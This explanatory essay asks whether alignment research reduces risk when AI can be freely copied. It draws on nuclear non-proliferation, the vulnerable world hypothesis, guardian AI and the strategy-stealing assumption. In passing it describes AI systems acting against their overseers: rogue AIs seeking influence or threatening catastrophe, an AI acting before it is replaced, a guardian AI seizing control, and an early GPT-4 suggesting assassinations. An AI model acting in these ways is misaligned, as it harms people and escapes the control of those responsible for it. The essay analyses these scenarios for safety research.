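# Can alignment research make advanced AI safe if AI cannot be controlled by export bans or licences?

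## How controlling AI differs from controlling nuclear material

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend and avoid serious harm. Its methods protect people only where someone applies them, so their value depends partly on who runs powerful AI systems and whether anyone can control who does. The usual comparison is with nuclear weapons, which governments have kept out of most countries' hands for eighty years. Some leaders of AI companies have suggested a similar arrangement for their own products. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a guide for governing AI. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have argued for an agency on the same scale. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary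 in AI Frontiers, cites both examples and rejects the comparison.

How well the comparison between AI and nuclear controls holds depends mostly on what each technology physically consists of and how much of that people can copy.

### What an AI capability consists of

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them with a user's request to compute an answer. To train the network, developers start with random weights, feed it enormous amounts of text and other data, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. After more training to shape how the model behaves, the developer has a file containing the final weights.

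*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to this process (data, algorithms and compute) plus the people who put them together. If "algorithms" covers both written code and know-how, counting those separately and adding the finished weights gives six parts: data, code, know-how, compute, people and weights.

| Part | What it is | What a second copy takes |
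|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Copying a file |
| Code | The programs that train and run the model | Copying a file |
| Training data | The text, images and other material the model learns from | Copying a great many files |
| Methods | Know-how about designing and training models well | A paper, a conversation, a few lines of code |
| Skilled people | Researchers and engineers | Years of education, or a better salary offer |
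| Compute | Chips, data centres and electricity | Factories, buildings and power stations |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a current model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. The file is about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese technology site IT Home. The compressed version fits on a portable drive. Copying the full version over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about twelve hours and leaves the original in place.

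AI methods can leak in more ways than model weights can. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). The study identifies 44 routes by which an outsider could obtain this know-how. Some insights are compact enough to leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. To protect them against the most capable states, a company might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, limits on its researchers' travel and perhaps government help.

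People are the awkward row in the table. Nobody can copy an engineer, but an engineer who changes employer takes the methods along.

### Open-weight and closed models

A closed model is available only through its developer's service. The model runs in a data centre, and users receive only its answers. The developer can therefore monitor what people ask for, filter requests and answers, close an account, or withdraw the model.

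An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it. They can also change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, at a small fraction of the original training cost. The developer cannot recall the copies. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe the risks of such models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release.

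Whether a model is open or closed depends on how its developer releases it, and a closed model can become open within days. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and promised to publish the weights. In early November it put them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, which made the model available for what TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls "independent deployment". The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the few lines of code that a user needs to load the model. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do whatever a person who downloads open weights can do.

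### Misuse and loss of control

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks cover broad effects, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. Malicious use, or misuse, occurs when people use an AI system to cause harm, for example to commit fraud, carry out cyberattacks or get help with a biological or chemical weapon. Loss of control, which they class as a malfunction, occurs when an AI system causes harm by acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

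The damage from misuse and from loss of control may look the same, but the remedies differ. Suppose an AI system shuts down a hospital's computers. If a criminal told it to, that is misuse, because the system did what its user wanted. If a technician asked it to test a different network and it broke into the hospital's along the way, that is loss of control. Making the system follow its user's intentions more faithfully would help prevent the technician's accident, but it wouldn't stop the criminal and might even help them. To stop the criminal, the system has to refuse or someone else has to notice the attack.

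### What alignment researchers produce

Alignment research in the broad sense addresses both problems. It produces training methods that make a model more likely to behave as intended, and tests such as "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. It also produces tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, and safeguards, which are any measures that stop a model from helping with harm.

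Some safeguards are part of the model itself. A developer can train it to refuse certain requests, or filter weapons-related material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Others are separate from the model, such as a second program that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. Developers combine safeguards because each one sometimes fails. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), an update to the series, describes safeguards used in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. It also reports tests in which sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

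All of these products are information. A training method is a paper and some code, a test is a set of questions with a scoring program, and a filter is usually another, smaller model. They therefore belong in the rows of the table for things that are easy to copy, and the people who hold them often have little reason to keep them to themselves. Casper and Mindermann argue that countries and companies can agree on research priorities and share much of what they learn with little or no loss of competitive advantage, except in areas of sensitive intellectual property.

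However, people who can copy a safeguard will not necessarily use it. A filter around a model works only while the host keeps it switched on. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets whatever the developer trained into them, but not the filters or monitoring that the developer ran alongside the model.

### Why governments could control nuclear material

The design of a nuclear bomb is information too, and it spread despite official secrecy. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues, citing historical studies of proliferation, conclude that knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to get one.

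A would-be bomb builder lacks the physical material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither can be mined. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons typically use uranium with around 90 per cent. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which is chemically the same and only about one per cent heavier, so separating the two takes long chains of centrifuges running for months. Plutonium comes out of nuclear reactors, and extracting it from the spent fuel takes a heavily shielded chemical plant. As a rule of thumb, the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough for one bomb.

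Inspectors can count nuclear material. According to Sastry and colleagues, much of their work is recording who makes it, where it goes and what becomes of it, and checking those records with site visits, remote monitoring and serial numbers. Because the material is radioactive, instruments can detect it at a border and help to identify it. Inspectors can also use a country's enrichment capacity to estimate its "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one weapon.

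Nuclear controls have worked well, though imperfectly, and they have taken much effort. North Korea built up its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks. But Sastry and colleagues count no case of nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years, and they think the controls are likely part of the reason. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, write that enforcement has taken a treaty, the IAEA, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think nuclear nonproliferation was "at least somewhat enforceable" because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around.

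### Stolen designs, stolen models and the chips to run them

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan contrasted AI with physical weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center. A thief who takes code already has the weapon and doesn't need the materials and factory required to build a physical weapon from a stolen design.

Someone with a copy of a small piece of malicious software has nearly everything needed to use it, but a large AI model also needs substantial hardware. To answer at a useful speed, a model's weights generally have to sit in the memory of the chips that do the calculating. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro alone would fill eighteen of them, and IT Home's report all but rules out running it on a single machine with consumer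 graphics cards. A terrorist group with the file on a portable drive would still need to buy or rent a rack of expensive equipment to run one copy, and far more to run thousands at once.

Training needs even more compute, often thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre, and the nuclear comparison fits best here. Sastry and colleagues compare the two production processes. Uranium ore is mined and enriched to make fuel or weapons material, while raw materials are made into chips, which are then used to train a model. Both processes are slow and costly, and both could in principle be monitored. Sastry and colleagues add that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and can be reused afterwards.

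The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model has been trained, because the model can be copied easily, whereas enriched uranium stays scarce after it is made. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. The nearest equivalent would be weapons-grade uranium that anyone could duplicate overnight once a single plant had produced it. A person with moderate expertise who obtains the weights can skip training and needs only the much smaller amount of compute required to run the model.

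Other differences also make an inspector's job harder:

- Chips are not radioactive, so customs officers have a harder time finding them at a port.
- The same model can write advertising copy or malicious software, whereas enriched uranium has few uses and its level of enrichment is a strong clue to which one its owner has in mind.
- The amount of compute that a given ability requires keeps falling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023 in which better methods halved it about every eight months. At that rate a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 44 of the same chips three years from now. Physics sets a floor under the amount of plutonium in a bomb, and nobody knows of a comparable floor for AI that is anywhere near.
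- A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world. The writers of the AI Frontiers commentary observe that AI's value rises by degrees with performance, which makes it hard to say at what point a country "has" it.

It is disputed whether chips can still serve as a point of control for AI, as uranium did for nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues regard compute as the most governable input to AI, partly because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. An AI Frontiers article calls compute only the closest thing AI has to plutonium, and cites smuggling and better algorithms as ways around controls.

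### Export control, licensing and non-proliferation

Non-proliferation is a policy of preventing a dangerous capability from reaching more actors. Governments can pursue this aim with several legal tools.

An export control is a legal requirement for government permission before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. It can cover a chip, a file, or a technical explanation to a foreign colleague. The AI Frontiers article compares the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. The article argues that where outsiders can find or build a substitute, an export control gives the country that imposes it some time before competitors catch up.

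Licensing legally requires anyone to get government permission before developing or releasing a model. It applies to a country's own companies as well as to foreigners, and it can apply before a model's weights leave the developer. It also requires much more of a government than border checks do. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose licensing, think that to enforce non-proliferation for AI effectively, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones, under licences that give it continuing authority over which models anyone may release.

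## The case that one safe AI does not stop others from building dangerous ones

If governments cannot keep powerful AI from everyone who wants it, some of the people who run it will have no interest in safety research. The sceptical argument about alignment research starts from those people. It has five steps:

1. Advanced AI is dangerous unless the people who build it make it safe.
2. Safety methods bind only those who use them.
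3. People can copy AI, so no law can keep it from everyone else.
4. One careless or hostile actor with a dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe.
5. Therefore safety research does not lower the risk to the world.

The writers who have put the argument best each defend part of this list, and most of them stop short of the last line.

The first premise is empirical, but both sides usually grant it, because people who think AI is safe by default have little reason to argue about safety research. The premise that safety methods bind only the people who use them is true almost by definition. One possible exception is that a safe AI might protect people from an unsafe one. The premise about copying is empirical and combines two claims. The first, that people can copy weights, is certainly true. The second, that no law can keep capable AI from the people most likely to misuse it, doesn't follow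 from the first, because whether a law can do this also depends on chips, security and diplomacy.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that one careless actor is enough to cause a catastrophe, which is also an empirical claim. If a catastrophe took a hundred careless actors, or if defenders could usually contain a single one, every developer who adopted a working safety method would make the world safer. The sceptical conclusion would then fail even if copying could not be controlled at all.

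### The second system problem

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight makes this argument through a short story in *The second system problem*. Suppose that AI smarter than people is dangerous by default, but that careful people can learn to build it safely. A careful builder does so, and the AI never hurts anyone. An acquaintance is impressed and builds another, but gets the safety part wrong, and the second AI kills everybody. To prevent this, somebody had to make the first AI safe and also stop anyone from building an unsafe one, "anywhere, forever".

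Governments could try to stop others from building dangerous AI by regulating development, keeping the research secret, restricting hardware or watching everyone all the time. Dynomight thinks these measures might work, but that they have little to do with the technical problem of alignment and may be harder to get right. This is a more modest position than the premise about copying. On this view, somebody has to control who builds AI, but it remains an open question whether that is possible.

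The story is also a little unfair to the careful builder, because its ending depends on two details. The first is that the acquaintance doesn't use the safe method. The acquaintance has no wish to die, and would presumably have used it if the builder had published it and it cost little. The second is that the first AI does nothing while someone nearby builds the AI that will destroy it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

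Dynomight's essay opens with a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had also found that anyone could set one off with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He could not warn his colleagues without spreading the recipe, and if he said nothing, someone else would find it. The government might close the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It might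 confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Cities would be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this by three features:

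- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

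The more damage each incident does, the fewer people need to be capable of causing one for civilisation to be at risk. Bostrom imagines a world in which a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a germ that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

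If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each group has a one in a thousand chance, the total is about 1 per cent for ten groups and about 63 per cent for a thousand. This is why Bostrom writes that a single actor's decision to be more careful "would do basically nothing" about weapons this easy to make.

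His own example from AI is a different kind of vulnerability, in which powerful actors have bad incentives. In a race to build superintelligent machines, the leading developer may have to either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone who will take bigger risks. One developer's caution may not help much in such a race either, but the people involved are ordinary competitors rather than would-be mass murderers.

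Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and claims only that it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, he notes that many people believe small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, hacking and so on, but says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. Past trends offer limited reassurance about a new technology, but Hanson's objection is fair against anyone who treats "one actor is enough" as established.

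The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, connects the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Such systems would speed up science and so might uncover what he calls "recipes for ruin" that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found. Whether humans controlled the AI would matter little, because the danger comes from the power it gives people.

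Nielsen's example of someone who would use that power is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and by one historian's account police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked. The case supports him on motive but counts against him on ability, at least for the world before AI, because a large organisation with money and chemists tried repeatedly and fell far short.

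There is another reason to doubt that one dangerous system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the first AI systems to turn against people may be no stronger than the people and machines opposing them. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model that expects to be replaced within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. Such an early attempt would probably fail, and would warn everyone else.

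### When the safe AI does what it is told

In Dynomight's story, the safe AI fails to prevent the dangerous one, but the AI researcher Andrew Critch has pointed out that a safe AI might also help to build a dangerous one. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant that faithfully does what its user intends. A user asks it to write the software for training a much more powerful model, and gives no thought to making that model safe. The assistant writes good code, as its makers hoped, and this brings the user closer to having an unsafe system than a worse assistant would have. Critch adds that people once considered this science fiction, and that it is now standard practice.

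Critch uses the example to attack the belief that some technical research is good for humanity wherever it ends up. He makes the same point about tools for inspecting a model's insides, which help developers to build faster, and about AI that tells the truth, because someone can ask it truthful questions about how to build something dangerous. In his view no technical advance is safe in itself. Its safety depends on the society that receives it, so researchers need some account of who will use their work and for what. (He also thinks that safety advances nearly always speed up AI development, which is a separate claim.)

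Readers of Critch's essay raised two good objections. One reader said that in his example alignment succeeds and a misfortune follows, and that research on obedience may still be worth doing. If AI that nobody can steer is much more dangerous than AI that takes orders from the wrong people, making AI more obedient helps on average, even though it sometimes helps the wrong people. Another reader suggested aiming at human flourishing instead of obedience. Critch shared that aim but answered that nobody can check whether purely technical work will serve it without knowing how businesses, governments and individuals will use the results.

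Some owners have bad intentions from the start. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "bad principal problem". In economics and law, a principal is the person on whose behalf someone else acts. If an AI system's principal is a totalitarian government that wants to watch its whole population, better alignment makes the system more useful for surveillance. It also removes a risk of accidents that might have deterred the government from using the system.

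Whether alignment reduces misuse depends on whose intentions the system follows. OpenAI trains its chatbots to refuse some requests, so closer alignment with OpenAI makes them less likely to help a user with a weapon, while closer alignment with the user makes them more likely to. Guest and colleagues cite an early internal version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. When a tester posed as someone who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can retrain it to serve them instead of the developer, which makes the bad principal problem worse.

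In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, Friederich (2023) makes a similar case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He argues that AGI systems would create catastrophic risks even if they always tried to do what their operators wanted, mainly because of the power involved. The 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if nobody stops the spread of AGI that obeys orders and can improve itself, more and more people will have one, until somebody gives an order that ends in disaster.

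Guest and colleagues still expect support for alignment research to be highly beneficial if its funders guard against such side effects. Their main remedies for bad principals are to keep large computing clusters away from malicious actors and to restrict who can get the weights of the most powerful models. Someone who accepts the premise about copying will say that these controls fail.

### A guardian AI

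One proposal is for the builders of the first very powerful safe AI to ask it to defend the world against later ones. Alignment research would then protect everyone, even from careless developers. Dynomight finds that this proposal conflicts with the usual ways of making AI safe, most of which limit what the AI can do.

| Kind of guardian | What makes it safer | How an unrestricted rival wins |
|---|---|---|
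| Bounded | It has limited abilities | The rival outsmarts it |
| Genie | It follows orders and pursues no goals independently | The rival acts on its own initiative |
| Oracle | It answers questions and does nothing else | The rival acts while the guardian can only give advice |
| Boxed | It has little access to the outside world | The rival steals nuclear launch codes out of the guardian's reach |

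So the builders lift the limits on the guardian AI. They give it control of all weapons systems so that nobody else can misuse them. They let it monitor the world's living things and release protective viruses without asking, because a person might approve the cure for an engineered plague too late. They use a different method to control it, such as having a weaker AI supervise it or making its workings clear enough for people to check.

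Even a supervised guardian AI may not be enough, because if supervision makes it at all slower or less capable, someone who builds an equally advanced AI without supervision will have the stronger system. Safe AIs are a subset of all possible AIs, so the most capable safe AI can at most equal the most capable AI overall. Dynomight sees three ways to avoid this problem.

The guardian could enforce a ban on new AI by whatever means necessary. Bostrom says the world lacks policing good enough to stop any small group and an authority that can overrule states, and the guardian would provide both. Its builders would have to be willing to give the order. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the possibility that the people in charge won't have the nerve, since they would in effect be taking over the world. A government might be bolder, but the risk of nuclear war would be higher. Nielsen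 calls this kind of dominance by one organisation totalitarian, and thinks nothing else would prevent others from building superintelligence too.

The guardian might have such a large head start that no later AI ever catches up. A lead of months or years is not enough unless the guardian can make it permanent, and the faster capabilities spread, the less time it has to do so.

One option is to make AI safe without making it less capable. The most capable safe AI might be as capable as any AI at all. Nobody has shown this, and each of the limits in the table makes AI safer but less capable.

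Supporters of a guardian AI can reply that better laws, vaccines and computer security are imperfect and only delay the danger, whereas a superintelligence that shared human aims could keep the peace indefinitely. But it would have to push aside existing governments, which would resist, and this again raises the question of who gets to order it to do so.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

The guardian dilemma treats the two AIs as equal except for their restrictions. In practice, a guardian might run on a national supply of chips while its rival runs in a rented server room. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training method used to make ChatGPT polite, has worked out what happens when the safe side has far more resources.

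*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes its name from a proof about certain games in which players take turns and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any move, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

Christiano imagines a world in which people control 99 per cent of resources and an AI with other aims controls 1 per cent and seeks influence over the future. If people have equally capable AI that does what they want, they can copy whatever methods the rogue AI uses. Following an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, he pictures people dividing into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the rogue AI and each using its strategy. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence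 as the rogue AI, leaving people with 99 per cent of the total. They could probably do better, because a majority can often stop a minority from doing something bad.

If that is right, a guardian can be somewhat less capable than its rivals and still work. If safety halves what a system achieves with given resources, the people's 99 units still do the work of about 50, against the rogue's one. Dynomight's hope that safety might be free also becomes a practical target. Researchers can try to lower the alignment tax, which is the speed, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe, until a large majority can easily bear it.

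Christiano does not believe that the assumption is strictly true. He calls it a good enough approximation for planning, and lists eleven ways in which it might fail. The most important is a failure to align AI in the first place, since people cannot copy a strategy that begins with "build a very smart AI" if theirs won't do what they want. Several others bear on the guardian:

- An AI that wants only to make paperclips can threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. People may have no equivalent threat to make.
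- A minority that holds 1 per cent might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of it. The majority cannot copy that move.
- An AI may put everything it has into long-term influence while people spend most of their wealth on living well. If people invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of influence rises from 1 per cent to nearly 10.
- If an AI's aim is "whatever this person wants", an attacker can redirect it by manipulating the person.

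Wei Dai, another researcher, took the last kind of problem further in an exchange under the essay. Dai argued that an AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes as well as their wishes, and so will do worse than an AI that pursues a fixed goal with all its skill. Christiano answered that he had in mind a broader kind of deference, in which the AI gathers resources and options for its users and leaves them in control. The two did not settle the matter. Rohin Shah agreed that people who began with aligned AI and 99 per cent of resources would probably keep those resources, but was unsure how the world would get into that position. He worries instead about scenarios in which people deploy powerful AI without having solved alignment.

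For this question, a more damaging objection came from a reader who compared the assumption to a gunfight in which a slow gunfighter plans to copy whatever his opponent does, but the opponent shoots first and it is too late to copy him. The reader thought that a rogue AI, or a group using AI to destroy humanity, would have a high chance of success with as little as 0.25 per cent of the world's resources, because current technology favours attackers so heavily. Another reader replied that Christiano had already discussed such cases, and that the assumption requires only that the majority has some equally good strategy, not necessarily one of waiting and copying.

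That reply saves the assumption as game theory, but it does little for people who didn't know they had an opponent. Christiano is mainly concerned with who holds influence in the long run, and a majority share of influence is worth little to people a pandemic kills before then. A large majority with safe AI should be able to contain a small minority without it if the damage an attacker can do grows roughly with its resources. But even a majority of 99 to 1 gives no protection against an attack that needs few resources, can kill millions and can't be blocked.

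In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) thinks that in many scenarios powerful, well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop bad ones, because attack is easier than defence, people would not trust the good AGIs with enough power, and resources are limited. He doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. His remaining options are extreme, and include forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI and relying on friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct. Byrnes and Christiano disagree mainly about the future balance between attack and defence, which neither the vulnerable world hypothesis nor the strategy-stealing assumption can settle.

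### Useless, or not sufficient?

The sceptical argument's premises support the claim that safety research is insufficient, but not its stronger conclusion that the research does not lower global risk. If a safety method has no effect on the systems of people who ignore it, and one of those systems could cause a catastrophe, then someone must also stop those people, limit the damage they can do, or persuade them to use the method. This follows even if governments could control AI but have not yet done so.

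The fact that one actor could cause a catastrophe does not make safety research useless, because the research could still make a catastrophe less likely. A single cigarette can burn down a forest, but a forest with fewer smokers burns less often. Safety research would make no difference only if the people who ignored it made catastrophe practically certain on their own, and if safe AI did nothing to help defenders.

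In a related case, Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from easily made weapons by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The cut is so small because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause a catastrophe. It might be one, or several hundred, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving a number moves it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 7.5 per cent of the range if the possibilities span four powers of ten. This way of counting is pessimistic, but the risk still falls, and a 5 per cent cut in the risk of losing civilisation would be worth a great deal of research.

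Alignment research can do much more about carelessness than about malice. A careless developer does not want its AI to run out of control and will probably adopt a safety method that is cheap and works, but a terrorist has no use for a model that refuses to help with terrorism.

The sceptic's opening premise, that advanced AI is dangerous unless its builders make it safe, also applies to the one AI project that a perfect system of bans and licences would allow. A government that had stopped every rival would still need its own system to behave as intended. Control over who has AI could replace alignment research only if it stopped everyone, including the controllers, from building dangerous AI.

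Most writers who make this argument accept the weaker conclusion. Dynomight calls technical alignment "only the beginning of our problems". *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), an essay by someone who believes that people can solve technical alignment, grants that even then a good outcome is not guaranteed. Nielsen compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics, which is probably necessary but harmful if it takes over the training. He also claims that much alignment work has already raised the risk by speeding up AI development. That claim would need separate evidence, because none of the argument's five steps covers how safety research changes what developers do.

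## The case that safety methods spread as easily as AI does

The sceptical argument depends on people being able to copy AI, but people can copy safety methods too. If one developer finds a way to stop models from deceiving their users and publishes it, every other developer can use it at once. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can easily shut others out. A published alignment method fits that definition well, and better than nuclear safeguards do, because an inspector can visit only one site at a time.

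Copying the weights of a well-aligned model also copies its alignment, although whoever has the weights can change that by retraining the model.

Some developers already publish safety methods in a form that rivals can use. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes with code for a technique that trains a model on documents about how it should behave, before the usual alignment training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Anyone who hosts a larger model can put Shieldstral in front of it.

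Governments could spread safety methods on purpose. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the United States develop safer open-weight models and share the methods with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

Companies tend to produce too few public goods because whoever pays for one gets only a small part of the benefit. Guest and colleagues point out that alignment is a partial exception, because a system that does what its developer intends is also a better product. Companies therefore have strong reasons to fund alignment work that makes AI more useful. Guest and colleagues think governments and foundations add most by funding work that reduces large-scale risks without improving the product much.

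### The alignment tax

A developer can read a published method for free, but using it has drawbacks, known as the alignment tax. The developer may have to run extra training, pay for a second model that checks every request, or delay a launch for testing. The finished model may be worse at some tasks, or may refuse legitimate requests that look dangerous.

Whether a developer adopts a safety method depends on its cost, because the developer weighs that cost against its own losses and not the world's. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion, and a method lowers its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the catastrophe would wipe out the company, the method is worth about $450 million a year to its owners. If the same catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, the method is worth $90 billion a year to the world. If the company considers only its own value,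 it will adopt the method at $100 million a year but refuse it at $1 billion, even though the world would gain ninety times that amount. Researchers who make an existing method cheaper can therefore do as much good as those who invent a better one.

Some alignment failures can already be reduced with little training and little loss of general ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a model for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a data-centre chip. The best methods significantly reduced each failure while largely preserving general ability, and they also worked on models up to 4.7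 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. If the results hold up in production, a small company without an alignment team could have an AI agent adapt a method to its own model.

The experiment covered only failures that public tests can measure, and the agents used such tests to improve their methods. It doesn't show that a failure nobody knows how to detect would be cheap to fix. Protection against misuse can also require a bigger sacrifice than protection against accidents, since it may involve removing an ability that some customers want. Moonshot made that sacrifice when it filtered cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

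Someone other than the developer can also pay the extra cost of making a model safe. Hedlin suggests that the US government promise to buy open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars.

### Why unreliable AI is hard to sell

The commercial argument is that developers will accept much of the alignment tax voluntarily, because customers want AI they can rely on. A company that lets an AI agent handle its invoices does not want the agent to delete its accounts or obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email.

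A more ambitious version of the argument holds that alignment will become the main limit on how fast anyone can deploy advanced AI. Developers now train models largely on human judgements of their answers, but people won't be able to judge a plan, or 100,000 lines of code, that they can't understand. If a developer can't show that its system will obey the law, banks may refuse to install it and governments may refuse to allow it. On this view, even a developer that cares only about beating its rivals, or beating China, should spend much more on alignment than it does now.

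This version assumes that society will react strongly once people see what the systems can do. The precedent is early 2020, when most governments paid little attention to the new coronavirus and then, within weeks, closed much of their economies. Their response was often clumsy, and a response to dangerous AI might be too. But even a clumsy response would delay any system whose safety was in doubt, so a convincing safety method would be very valuable to its users.

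The argument is sound but limited, because customers mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital is usually not a customer of the model's developer. So commercial pressure should do more to produce agents that follow instructions than to produce models that refuse to help attack strangers.

Commercial pressure may also stop driving safety improvements before a system is safe enough for the public. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for the rest of society to benefit. Suppose a system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if launched, so its developer keeps it in the laboratory. Better alignment lowers the chance to 2 per cent, and the developer launches it, which puts the public in more danger than before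 even though the system is five times safer. Guest and colleagues suggest that regulators should be able to block such launches, but that is a form of the licensing that the sceptic considers hopeless.

### How much partial adoption is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that twenty developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent a year. Now suppose that someone publishes a method that cuts the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent for any developer who uses it.

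| Who uses the method | Yearly risk if failures are independent | Yearly risk if all failures share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 20 | 18.2% | 1% |
| 15 of the 20 | 6.3% | 1% |
| All 20 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
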